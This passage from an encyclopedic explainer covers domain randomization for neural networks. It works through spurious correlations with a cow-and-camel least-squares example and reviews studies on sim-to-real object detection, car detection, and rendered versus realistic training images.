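# Domain randomization: varying irrelevant image features so that neural networks generalize

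## What domain randomization is and how it breaks a spurious correlation

Domain randomization trains a neural network on images whose inessential properties, such as background color, surface texture, light direction or camera position, are chosen at random for each image while the correct answer stays the same. Because these properties then have no link with the answer, the network gains nothing by relying on them and is less likely to fail when they change. The method is best known from robotics, where it lets a robot learn in simulation and then work in a real room. The same reasoning applies to any network that learns from examples.

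A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. In the most common kind of training, each example pairs an image with a label, the correct answer for that image. An algorithm changes the weights step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Developers then run the network on test data, which are images that were not used in training.

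### Spurious correlations

Researchers usually get test data by shuffling one set of images and splitting it in two. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that most learning algorithms assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and that shuffling guarantees this. Data outside the laboratory isn't shuffled, so the assumption may not hold. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a hypothetical network trained to tell cows from camels on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network can classify nearly all of them correctly by calling green landscapes cows and beige ones camels, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

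The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which means that a feature predicts the correct answer in the training data but not where the network is used. The background is an irrelevant feature because it can change without changing the correct answer. A test set split at random from the same data will not expose the problem, because its cows also stand on grass.

This happens with real systems. When Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image recognizer, it labeled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They had 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest and trained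 a classifier on images from ten of them. It misclassified 19% of new images from those ten places and 41% of images from nine cameras not used in training, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new places. Background is therefore probably only part of the cause, since a cropped picture keeps the light and the camera angle.

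Larger models still rely on spurious correlations. CLIP is a widely used family of models that match images with text. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), links between objects and their usual backgrounds, such as zebras with grassland and sharks with water, are a dominant source of spurious correlations in models of this type. Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes report objects that are not there, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies the frequent pairing of objects and backgrounds in the training data as one important cause.

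### Simulators and the reality gap

A simulator is a program that computes what happens in an artificial scene. Many simulators also render the scene, drawing the picture a camera would take of it. Rendered images come with exact labels because the program placed every object. By contrast, in MS COCO, a standard collection of real photographs, the hand-drawn outlines around dogs and people are rough polygons that miss the finer detail (Nikolenko, 2019, *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*).

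Simulation saves even more in robotics. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that collecting the roughly 130,000 demonstrations used to train RT-1, a robot-control model, took 13 robots and 17 months. A simulated robot can practice without limit and breaks nothing when it fails. But motors, contacts and delays behave differently in simulation, and rendered images do not look like camera images. These differences, called the reality gap, make networks trained in simulation fail on real hardware.

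Instead of making the simulator more accurate, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, made the simulated pictures vary wildly, with unrealistic colors and patterns on every surface. They regarded improving the simulator as slow and error-prone, and simulators of the time could not model some effects, like play in the gears or wear and tear. They hypothesized that with enough variety the real world would look to the network like "just another variation", and a detector trained only on such pictures located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. The randomization range of a property is the interval from which its values are drawn, for instance from the weakest to the strongest light.

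Three neighboring techniques are easy to confuse with this one. Domain adaptation starts from a source domain, where data is easy to make, and a target domain, where the network will work and data is scarce, and it adjusts the model with data from the target. He and Xu give the example of GraspGAN, which translated simulated images to look more like real ones and cut the real data needed for a grasping task by up to a factor of fifty. Domain randomization needs no data from the target at all, and its result does not depend on one particular target. The two also combine. RCAN, another grasping system in He and Xu's survey, trained on randomized images and succeeded in 70% of real grasps with no real training data, then in 91% after further training on 5,000 real grasps. (Usage varies: Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain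 Randomization*, count domain randomization as one branch of domain adaptation.)

Data augmentation alters finished training images by cropping them, mirroring them or shifting their colors. Domain randomization in a simulator changes the scene before the image is rendered, which allows changes that are hard to make by editing a photograph. For example, moving the simulated camera shows another side of the object, with its shadow in the right place. Nikolenko distinguishes modifying real data from creating new data, but admits that the line is blurry. Cutting an animal out of a photograph and pasting it onto a random background is a borderline case.

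Simulators also let researchers randomize physics, such as an object's mass or the friction in a joint. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) lists visual and dynamics randomization as separate types. Changing a wall's color doesn't change the right action, but making an object heavier may mean the robot has to push harder. A robot with some memory can infer the force needed from how the object has just moved. The rest of this discussion covers only properties that don't change the correct answer.

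### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, each with equal probability. The image contains two cues. The animal's shape gives a number s = y + n, where n is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so s usually has the same sign as y. The background gives b = +1 for grass and b = −1 for sand, and b equals y in 95% of the training images.

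To keep the algebra short, let the classifier be as simple as possible. It computes u·s + v·b and answers "cow" if the result is positive. Training chooses the weights u and v by least squares, which means making the average of (y − u·s − v·b)² as small as it can be. Setting the derivatives with respect to u and v to zero gives two equations, in which E stands for the average over the training images:

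u·E[s²] + v·E[sb] = E[sy]

u·E[sb] + v·E[b²] = E[by]

The averages are easy to find. E[s²] is 2, of which 1 comes from the label and 1 from the noise. E[b²] and E[sy] are both 1. E[by] is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and E[sb] is 0.9 as well, because the noise in s has nothing to do with the background and averages out. So the equations become

2u + 0.9v = 1

0.9u + v = 0.9

with the solution u = 0.19/1.19 ≈ 0.16 and v = 0.9/1.19 ≈ 0.76. Nearly all the weight lands on the background. For a camel on grass to get the right answer, s would have to fall below −4.7, which happens about once in ten thousand times. The classifier in effect reads off the background. It scores 95% on images like those in training and 50%, the same as tossing a coin, once backgrounds have nothing to do with labels.

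Domain randomization redraws every background at random, grass or sand with equal chance, and keeps the labels. E[by] and E[sb] both become 0. The equations reduce to 2u = 1 and v = 0, so u is 0.5 and the classifier ignores the background. It answers by the sign of s alone and is right whenever the noise does not push s across zero, which is 84% of the time whatever the background.

If only half of the images get a new background, the average E[by] is 0.45, and the same two equations give weights of about 0.44 on shape and 0.25 on background. This table also shows what happens when the link is reversed, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand.

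| Training images with a redrawn background | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Accuracy, original link | Accuracy, no link | Accuracy, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.76 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Half | 0.44 | 0.25 | 93% | 80% | 68% |
| Nine in ten | 0.50 | 0.05 | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| All | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Randomizing half the images recovers 30 of the 34 points lost to the spurious correlation on unrelated backgrounds. Reversing the correlation is a harder test, and the half-randomized classifier still trails by 16 points on it. The classifier keeps giving the background some weight as long as any of the correlation remains in the training set.

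The table also shows that full randomization lowers accuracy from 95% to 84% on images where the original link holds. The background was informative in those images, and the classifier can no longer use it. Someone who knew that the classifier would only ever see cows on grass and camels on sand would do better not to randomize.

The accuracy lost by randomizing the background depends on how well the remaining cue, shape, predicts the label. With a quarter of the noise variance, shape alone is right 98% of the time, and the best possible rule using both shape and background would be only about 1.5 points more accurate. Least squares also somewhat exaggerates the drop in accuracy when the background is no longer linked to the label. Logistic regression, which is more commonly used for classification, would in this example score 96% with the original link and 66% with none. After randomization,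 it would score the same 84% whatever the link.

Experiments with images show the same tradeoff. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) colored pictures of handwritten digits so that color predicted the label 90% of the time in training, while the digit predicted it only 75% of the time. In the test set, they reversed the relationship between color and label. Ordinary training gave 90% accuracy under the training conditions and 10% on the test set. A classifier trained on data in which color and label were independent scored 75% on both, the most any classifier can get without using color.

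On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, with 90% of the birds on their usual background in training, their method lowered accuracy from the 91% of ordinary training to 85% when the test had the same mix of backgrounds. It raised accuracy from 66% to 83% when only 10% of the test birds were on their usual background. They gave more weight to the rare photographs, such as a waterbird on land, until background and label were independent, and added a penalty on any remaining dependence on the background. They did not redraw any backgrounds, but the averages in the equations above are the same as if they had.

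A simulator that always shows the same background causes a slightly different problem, because a background that never changes cannot correlate with the label. Add a constant term a to the classifier, so that it computes u·s + v·b + a, and let b be +1 in every training image. Training then determines that v + a must be 0, but not the value of v. The choices v = 0, a = 0 and v = 1, a = −1 fit the training images equally well. With the second choice, a test background of b = −1 shifts every output down by 2, and the classifier calls almost everything a camel. Which choice training reaches depends on its starting point and the algorithm. If b varies at random during training, the second choice produces errors that increase the loss, and v goes to 0. This example is closer to the robot's situation than the cow example is, since training on a simulated table with one fixed texture doesn't teach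 the network how to handle other textures.

### The general form

Rabinovitz and colleagues write the method down in general terms. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant factors x, such as the position of an object, and on irrelevant factors e, such as its texture. The developer controls the renderer and can therefore draw x and e independently. Training looks for the predictor f with the smallest expected loss

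L(f) = E over e, E over x, E over y given x, of loss( f(o(x, e)), y )

The label y depends on x but not on e. In the example above, x is the shape cue s and e is the background b after randomization.

To see why the best predictor ignores e, take the squared error and write m(x) for the average value of y when the relevant factors are x. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

E[(f(o) − y)²] = E[(f(o) − m(x))²] + E[(m(x) − y)²]

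The cross term vanishes because, once x is fixed, what is left of y is noise unrelated to the image. No predictor can reduce the second part. The first part is zero exactly when f(o) = m(x), which a predictor can achieve if the image still shows x. Since m(x) does not depend on e, the best predictor gives the same output whatever the texture or background.

Rabinovitz and colleagues prove a related result for a simple network in which one group of weights acts on features of x and another on features of e. They show that the network can reach its lowest possible loss with all the weights on e at zero. For any choice of weights, some value of e gives the lowest loss, and the average loss over all values of e cannot be lower than that. Fixing e at that value therefore doesn't raise the loss, and its contribution, now constant, can be moved into the constant term, leaving the weights on e at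 zero. They concede that a clean separation of features is an idealization, but they expect modern networks to be capable of something close to it.

Both arguments hold only if the image shows x clearly enough. Puli and colleagues study what happens when the image shows only mixtures. One cue measures the label minus the irrelevant factor, and another measures the label plus the irrelevant factor, each with a different amount of noise. Adding the two cues would cancel the irrelevant factor exactly, but the predictor with the lowest loss gives more weight to the less noisy cue, so some of the irrelevant factor stays in its output. If that factor later becomes tied to the label in a new way, the predictor can do worse than one that never looks at the image, even though its training data was perfectly randomized. Lighting is a common source of such mixtures. The brightness of a gray object depends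 on both its paint and the lamp, and the best way to judge the paint is to estimate the lamp as well.

The other condition is that the label must not depend on e, which is harder to guarantee when the label is computed from an image. In contrastive learning, a way of training without human labels, a network encodes one frame of a video and picks out the encoding of a later frame from many wrong ones. If the simulator gives every video its own random texture, the network can find the right frame by matching textures, so randomization has made texture a better cue.

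Rabinovitz and colleagues found this. They encoded the same scene in two different textures and measured how similar the encodings were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Across three simulated settings, the average similarity was 0.69 to 0.86 with ordinary randomization. It was 0.86 to 0.97 when they rendered the later frame in a new random texture, which makes the label independent of e again. They also had a robot arm use the encodings to push a cube to the place shown in a real photograph. The cube ended an average of 15.3 cm from the goal with ordinary randomization and 7.6 cm with the new texture in the later frame.

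### What the argument does not guarantee

The derivation compares predictors only on images that training can produce. A texture or color outside the randomization range has no effect on the loss, so the derivation doesn't determine the output for it. In the worked example, a predictor trained on 1,000 fully randomized images still has a weight of about 0.02 on the background by chance. This is harmless while b is +1 or −1, but if b were 40 at test time, it would add about 0.9 to the output, more than the shape cue usually contributes.

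Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on cart-pole, a simple game in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. They used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score as feedback, to train policies, networks that map what the program observes to its next action. During training, they drew the background color at random from half of all possible colors. They then tried the policies on a series of grays from white to black. The policies did not perform well on the darker half of the series, which had never occurred in training. Slaoui and colleagues conclude that the range of randomization should be as large as possible and should include the conditions in which the policy will be used.

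But a wider range of colors also made training harder. With an eighth of all colors allowed, the randomized policy learned more slowly than one that always saw a white background, and with half of them allowed, its final performance was also worse. In a car-racing game with every color allowed, the randomized policy failed to learn at all.

Randomizing one feature doesn't stop the classifier from relying on another that was left unvaried. Suppose the cow classifier has a third cue, camera height, that also agrees with the label in 95% of the images, and only the background is randomized. The background is now unrelated to everything else, so it drops out of the equations. Camera height gets the background's old weight of 0.76, and the weight on shape returns to 0.16. Accuracy is again 95% when camera height is linked to the label and 50% when it isn't. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization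 in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found in tests with robot arms that varying the camera position and table height improved success on real robots more than varying backgrounds, lighting and clutter, and that varying all five together worked best.

A low loss shows that the network's outputs are good for every value of e in the range, but a large network can achieve this with a separate solution for each value. The cow classifier cannot, because it has a single weight for shape. Slaoui and colleagues looked at the last hidden layer of their cart-pole networks, which holds the network's internal description of the scene just before it chooses an action. For the same positions of cart and pole, the randomized policy had clearly separate descriptions for a pink and a green background, and its scores varied a good deal from color to color. In a tiny maze with two equally good routes and an irrelevant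 number attached to each position, randomized policies took the same route for both values of the number only 86% of the time. Both routes earn the maximum reward, so training gives the policy no reason to choose consistently. Slaoui and colleagues propose instead training on a single background and adding a penalty whenever the internal description changes with the color. This gave steadier scores across colors, though it did not help much with colors outside the range.

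For photographs, the evidence that such a penalty is needed is more mixed. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) used an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around each bird in the waterbird photographs. They measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. With only the original photographs, GroupDRO, a training rule that concentrates on whichever combination performs worst, reached 91.6%, give or take 1.3 points. Using GroupDRO with the new pictures as extra training data gave 89.6%, and adding a stage that trains the network to encode the same bird alike on different backgrounds raised this to 92.5%. On this test, the painted backgrounds didn't help by themselves, and even with the extra stage the gain over GroupDRO alone was about the size of the run-to-run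 noise.

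## Training an object detector on randomly rendered images

Until 2017, most researchers who used rendered images to train object detectors chose realistic textures. They also tended to start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and then adjust it on their renderings. Tobin and colleagues expected this first stage, called pretraining, to be essential when they began their experiments with unrealistic images.

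The closest earlier result was *CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016), which trained a network in simulated hallways to steer a small drone from a single camera image, and then flew the drone in real buildings. Sadeghi and Levine drew wall textures from a pool of 200 materials such as wood, metal, carpet and stone, most of them realistic, and also randomized the lights, furniture and camera position. In one university building the drone had 6 collisions in 164 meters, compared with 13 in 162 meters for a network trained only to judge whether the next meter was clear. The CAD2RL drone also flew into a reflective glass door, a kind of surface the simulator did not contain.

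To test whether the randomization was responsible, Sadeghi and Levine compared how well different networks could mark the free space in 620 pictures, taken in two buildings with a camera that also records depth. A network trained on the randomized hallways did better than one trained on the same nine hallways with fixed textures and lights. Only the textures and lights differed, so this comparison isolates the effect of varying them. The network trained on randomized hallways also did much better than one trained on a realistic 3D scan of one of the two test buildings. Because the scan covers only one building, this second comparison doesn't separate the effect of realism from the effect of variety.

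But avoiding walls does not require much precision, and most of the textures were still realistic. Tobin and colleagues wanted to locate objects accurately enough for a robot to pick them up, using only textures that a few lines of code can generate.

### The procedure

They built 3D models of eight simple shapes (a cone, a cube, a cylinder, a pyramid, a tetrahedron and three kinds of prism) and trained a separate detector for each. They placed the simulated camera by hand so that its view roughly matched that of the real webcam. For every training image, the simulator then drew the following at random:

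- the position of the target on the table, and the number and shapes of the distractors, which are between 0 and 10 other objects that the detector has to ignore
- the texture of every object and of the table, the floor, the background and the robot, which is either one random color, a gradient between two random colors, or a checkerboard of two random colors
- the number of lights, their positions and directions, and the highlights they produce
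- the camera position, within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm around the hand-placed point, the camera's direction, which is toward a fixed point on the table and then up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) off in each direction, and its field of view, up to 5% wider or narrower
- the type and amount of random noise in the finished image

The training images come from the basic renderer of MuJoCo, a physics simulator. This renderer is fast and is not designed for photorealism. Each image's label is the position of the target object's center of mass.

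The network uses the convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard image network, which turn the picture into features by passing many small filters over it. Two smaller layers of 256 and 64 units follow, and then three outputs, the estimated coordinates of the object. The input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Training minimizes the squared distance between the estimated position (x̂, ŷ, ẑ) and the true one:

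loss = (x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)² + (ẑ − z)²

They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of about 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.001. The smaller steps helped to avoid a common failure in which the network placed every object at the center of the table. A network that gets no information from the image minimizes squared error by always predicting the average position. For each experiment they tried six combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images per training step) and reported the best network, so the reported errors may be slightly too low.

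### What the network can still use

A target cube may be plain green in one training image and have a pink checkerboard pattern in the next, on a table that may be the same color. The detector therefore can't identify or locate the target by its color. The target's shape and size stay the same in every image, and its shape distinguishes it from the distractors, which come from the same set of eight objects.

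The detector also needs to convert an object's position in the image into a position on the table. A single image does not normally show how far away an object is, since a small object nearby can look the same as a large one farther off. Tobin and colleagues solved this problem by keeping the table at a fixed height. Because the object rests on a known plane, its position in the image determines its position on the table, as long as the direction of the camera is known.

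But the camera moves from image to image. A turn of 0.1 radians shifts the line of sight by 7 cm at a distance of 70 cm and by more than 10 cm at 105 cm, the nearest and farthest distances in the real test. A detector that ignored the turns would often be wrong by several centimeters. The trained detectors were wrong by only 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so they must have corrected for the camera's movement, presumably by using the edges of the table and the outline of the robot, which keep their shape whatever colors the simulator gives them. This correction also explains why nobody had to measure the exact position of the real camera.

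### Results on real images

Tobin and colleagues tested the detector on 480 webcam pictures, 60 for each shape, and measured the true positions with a grid on the tabletop. For each shape, 20 pictures showed the object alone, 20 showed it with distractors, and 20 showed it with distractors and partly covered by another object. They did not control the lighting, and tape and wires were lying on the floor.

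The detector was accurate to about 1.5 cm overall and remained fairly accurate in clutter. Averaged over the eight shapes, the error was 1.0 cm for an object on its own, 1.2 cm with distractors and 1.6 cm when the object was partly covered. Some errors were much larger than these averages. For a partly covered tetrahedron, the error was 3.2 cm, with a standard deviation of 5.8 cm. The errors were also about three times as large as in simulation, so the varied training images had narrowed the reality gap but not closed it. Still, the accuracy was comparable to that of an older method that matches image features to a 3D model and needs higher-resolution images.

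Two of the most reliable detectors were accurate enough for grasping. The researchers passed their position estimates to standard motion-planning software, and a robot tried to pick up the target in 20 increasingly cluttered scenes per detector. It succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts, including some in which the target was next to an object of the same color. The researchers then trained a detector for a can of Spam, which has a printed label, using the plain geometric shapes as distractors. In the test, the distractors were other food packages that had not appeared in training, and the robot picked up the can in 9 of 10 attempts.

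### Which parts of the procedure mattered

Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure one at a time, training each version on 20,000 images. The table gives the average error in centimeters on real images.

| Training images | Object alone | With distractors | Partly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
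| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Adding distractor objects to the training images made by far the largest difference. A detector trained without them is nearly as accurate when the target is alone on the table, but too inaccurate for grasping when the table is crowded. This is the kind of failure a spurious correlation would cause. If the target is the only object in every training image, the network can locate it by finding whatever is on the table and doesn't need to learn its shape.

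Varying the camera gave a modest improvement. Adding noise had almost no effect on the final error, though a little noise made training more stable.

The number of textures mattered too. With 10,000 training images, the error rose clearly when the images had fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lights. With 1,000 sets, training on 10,000 images was not much better than training on 1,000, although the 10,000 images showed the objects in ten times as many positions. When there are few images, new textures help more than new positions.

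Pretraining was unnecessary. A pretrained network was fairly accurate with 5,000 rendered images and improved up to about 50,000. A network that started from random weights, and was therefore trained without any photographs, needed more images but ended up nearly as good. It was the best network in 13 of the 24 combinations of shape and test condition.

### Detecting cars

In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA tried the same approach on cars in street scenes, a harder case than eight plain shapes on a table. Their detectors had to draw a box around every car in pictures from KITTI, a collection of real images recorded from a moving car.

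A rendering program placed up to 14 cars at random positions and angles in an empty 3D scene, choosing from 36 models of ordinary sedans and hatchbacks. It also placed cones, spheres, trees, pedestrians and other shapes at random around the cars. These "flying distractors" train the network to ignore nearby patterns and to detect cars that are partly hidden. Each car got a texture cut from one of about 8,000 photographs, so a car might be covered with a picture of a beach. The program lit the scene with 1 to 12 lights, viewed it from a random camera position, and used another random photograph as the background. It could produce 30 labeled images per second.

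For comparison they used Virtual KITTI, a set of rendered videos made to match real KITTI scenes as closely as possible. They scored detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, recall is the share of real cars it finds, and AP averages precision over all levels of recall. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

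They trained three detector designs on each set and tested them on 500 real images. The most accurate design, Faster R-CNN, scored 78.1 with the randomized images and 79.7 with Virtual KITTI. The other two did better with the randomized images. R-FCN scored 71.5 against 64.6, and SSD scored 46.3 against 36.1. All six scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers stopped training when performance on the test images stopped improving.

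Then they continued training on real KITTI images with a learning rate ten times smaller, a step called fine-tuning. With all 6,000 real images, the detector first trained on randomized images reached an AP of 98.5, which was 2.1% better than a detector trained on the real images alone and 1.6% better than one first trained on Virtual KITTI. The more real images they added, the better the randomized set did relative to Virtual KITTI. Tremblay and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images' resemblance to KITTI matters less once the network has real KITTI images to learn from.

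Two of Tremblay and colleagues' findings differ from the tabletop results. Leaving out the distractors reduced performance by only 1.1%, probably because the background photographs were already cluttered. And pretraining on real photographs helped a good deal, even with a million rendered images. The difficulty of the task seems to explain this better than the rendered images' lack of realism, which is the explanation Tremblay and colleagues give. The tabletop images were no more realistic, and pretraining hardly mattered there. A street scene contains far more visual variety than a table with a few blocks on it, and real photographs may supply some of that variety.

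### What random placement throws away

At high recall, where a detector has to find the difficult cars as well as the obvious ones, training on the randomized images gave lower precision than training on Virtual KITTI. Tremblay and colleagues suspected this was because their cars floated anywhere in the scene, whereas real cars are in lanes or in rows along the curb.

The same group tested this more strictly in *Structured Domain Randomization* (Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues, 2018), which required the shared area to be at least 70% of the combined area and included small and partly hidden cars. They also made a new set of images that were still random but followed the structure of a street. The program picks one of about 20 scenarios, such as a suburban road with four lanes and a sidewalk. It draws the curve of the road, the position of the sun, the clouds and the camera angle at random,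 then puts cars in lanes, pedestrians on sidewalks and houses beside the road, each at a random point. This table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN on 7,500 real KITTI images. "Hard" includes all the cars, and "easy" only the large and clearly visible ones.

| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI, only the copies of real scenes | 2,200 | 49.6 | 44.8 | 33.6 |
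| Virtual KITTI, complete | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Random placement | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Random placement within a street | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

The first two rows weaken the earlier result. Tremblay and colleagues had used only about 2,500 Virtual KITTI images, and the complete set is much better than that small core. Plain randomization scores lower than the complete set at every level of difficulty. More images would not have helped, since plain randomization still scored only 25.6 on the hard cars with 100,000 images, while the structured version scored 43.7 with 1,000.

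As in the example of the cows and camels, random placement removes a link from the training data that also holds where the detector is used, in this case the link between cars and roads. The loss is small for a large car in full view, because its shape is nearly enough to identify it. But when a car occupies only a few pixels, the road around it may be the best evidence available.

Structured randomization did not match training on real images from the same dataset as the test images. On a subset of 1,500 test images, a detector trained with it scored 52.5 on the hard cars, compared with 88.8 for one trained on 6,000 real KITTI images. But a detector trained on 70,000 real images from BDD100K, a different driving dataset, scored only 45.6. Prakash and colleagues point out that real datasets also differ from one another, as images from camera traps in different places do.

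### Realistic or random?

By this time other researchers were arguing for more realism. Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues (2019), in *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object Instance Detection*, rendered household and warehouse objects inside detailed models of rooms. They let the objects fall onto tables and shelves under simulated gravity, and simulated the physical paths of light so that shadows and reflections were correct. As a baseline, they rendered the same objects in the same poses with a simple renderer and pasted them onto random photographs. Training on the realistic images instead raised average AP by as much as 24 points on one set of real test images and 11 on another.

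Realistic rendering accounts for at most part of the 24-point gain. On that test set, the objects were rendered in a model of the same kind of warehouse shelf that appears in the test images. When Hodaň and colleagues rendered them just as realistically in an unrelated room, the gain fell to 11 points with one network and disappeared with another (51.6 against 52.7 for the baseline). The matching surroundings therefore contributed at least as much as the realistic lighting. Rendering each image for 720 seconds instead of 15 added about 6 points where the lighting was complex but made little consistent difference on the shelf. The baseline also differed from the domain randomization of Tobin and colleagues in that the objects kept their own colors. Those colors are relevant when the task is to find one particular box of crayons, so a network trained without them is at a disadvantage.

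The case for realistic rendering is stronger for shiny objects, because a polished surface shows a distorted image of the room, which random textures cannot imitate. *Training Object Detectors on Synthetic Images Containing Reflecting Materials* (2019) compares three ways of making images and concludes that only photorealistic rendering combined with randomization had the potential to produce robust detectors for such objects. *Photo-realistic Neural Domain Randomization* (2022) also combines the two, using a neural network as a fast substitute for a physical renderer so that lights and materials can vary at random while the images stay realistic. It identifies realistic variation of the lighting as the key to working on new images.

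At the other end are low-level tasks such as optical flow, estimating how each point moves between two frames. Nikolenko describes evidence that networks learn this well from chairs pasted onto unrelated photographs. Imitating the flaws of the particular camera, such as lens distortion and blur, did help. He concluded in 2019 that the general question of realism was open.

The best recent comparison is *SynthRender and I-AsSET* by Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026). They trained detectors for 32 industrial parts, such as screws, washers and steel balls, on 4,000 rendered images and tested them on 508 real ones. They measured performance by mAP@50, the AP averaged over the 32 classes, with the same 50% overlap rule as in the first car experiment. They changed one factor at a time and trained each version six times. The detector scored 92.5 with materials that an expert had matched to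 the real parts by hand, and 95.1 with materials drawn at random from a set of physically plausible ones.

In another version they made the 3D models by scanning the real parts. Using the scanned surface colors gave 86.6, and replacing them with random materials on the same scanned shapes gave 92.8. A scan records the shadows and highlights present when it was made, and the detector learns them as if they belonged to the part. Replacing random backgrounds with a realistic scan of the test environment made almost no difference (92.1 against 92.5). The warehouse shelf had a large effect, but it changed the lighting and the arrangement of the objects as well as the background.

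The random materials reduced the detector's confusion between parts made of the same material, such as a ridged screw and a plain one, and it missed fewer steel balls. But it confused O-rings with washers more often, because it could no longer use the material to tell them apart when their outlines looked alike. This drawback fits the pattern seen with the cars. Araya-Martinez and colleagues recommend random materials when lighting and surfaces will vary, and carefully matched ones for a controlled setting where the material is a reliable clue.

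### Detectors trained on rendered images in 2025 and 2026

Training on rendered images alone now works well for many known objects. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025) reports that the organizers of the BOP Challenge, a competition in finding objects and estimating their positions, supply entrants with more than two million rendered images of over 50,000 objects. The test uses other objects. *Synthetic-to-Real Object Detection using YOLOv11 and Domain Randomization Strategies* (2025) reports that a detector of the widely used YOLO family, trained only on rendered images, reached an mAP@50 of 91.0 on real images in a separate public competition. However, its developers chose each change by looking at predictions on the real test images, so the detector would probably score lower on new images.

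They had little alternative, because scores on rendered images are a poor guide to performance on real ones. In the tests on industrial parts, the version with hand-matched materials and the version with random materials both scored 99.3 on rendered images not used in training, but their scores on real images differed by 2.6 points. A developer with no real images could not have known which version to use.

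Adding real images also remains the easiest way to improve a detector. When Araya-Martinez and colleagues added a single real image to the 4,000 rendered ones, the score rose from 95.1 to 97.1. It reached 98.5 with five real images and 98.8 with ten. A small number of real images from the place of use may even be enough without any rendering. Hutter-Mironovova (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data*, compared detectors trained on 50 or 100 real images of fruit with others trained on 1,000 or 5,000 rendered images in which the lighting, positions and camera angle varied. Real images gave the highest accuracy, a combination came close, and rendered images alone gave less. All of the detectors started from weights pretrained on photographs, which helps explain how 50 images could be enough. The real training images showed plastic fruit on one background. When she tested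 on real fruit with a different background, every detector got worse, but those trained on both kinds of image held up better.

Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, review this literature and find that in several studies, increasing variation helped more than increasing realism. They doubt that variation can close the gap completely, because nobody can list in advance everything that will vary in the real world. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (2026) notes that a renderer reproduces only the variations that someone has modeled.

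Researchers still don't know why a handful of real images helps so much. One explanation that Hofmeijer and colleagues consider is that rendered images contain spurious correlations, such as a rendering artifact that appears wherever the target does, and that a few real images are enough to stop the network from relying on them. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real and on rendered images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. If so, the real images only have to correct how the network combines edges and textures, which takes much less data than learning to detect those features from scratch.

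## Choosing which features to vary and how often

A renderer changes only what a programmer tells it to change, so someone has to decide which features to vary. The basic criterion is that a feature may vary if changing it does not change the correct answer or, for a robot, the correct action. If the task is to locate a cube, the color of the wall behind it meets this criterion, but the cube's position does not because it is the answer.

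Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, connect this criterion to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. In that field, an intervention means setting a variable's value instead of observing it. In ordinary photographs, the animal influences the background because farmers keep cows on grass. Choosing the background at random removes that influence. On this reading, domain randomization in a simulator is an intervention before rendering, and data augmentation is an intervention after it.

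For robots, Mozifian and colleagues state the criterion in terms of rewards. Two situations are equivalent, or bisimilar, if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent situations with the same probabilities. A change to the scene is safe if the changed task is equivalent to the original in this sense. They also borrow a theorem that the data are enough to identify the variables the reward depends on if that dependence is linear with normally distributed noise and training includes an intervention on every variable.

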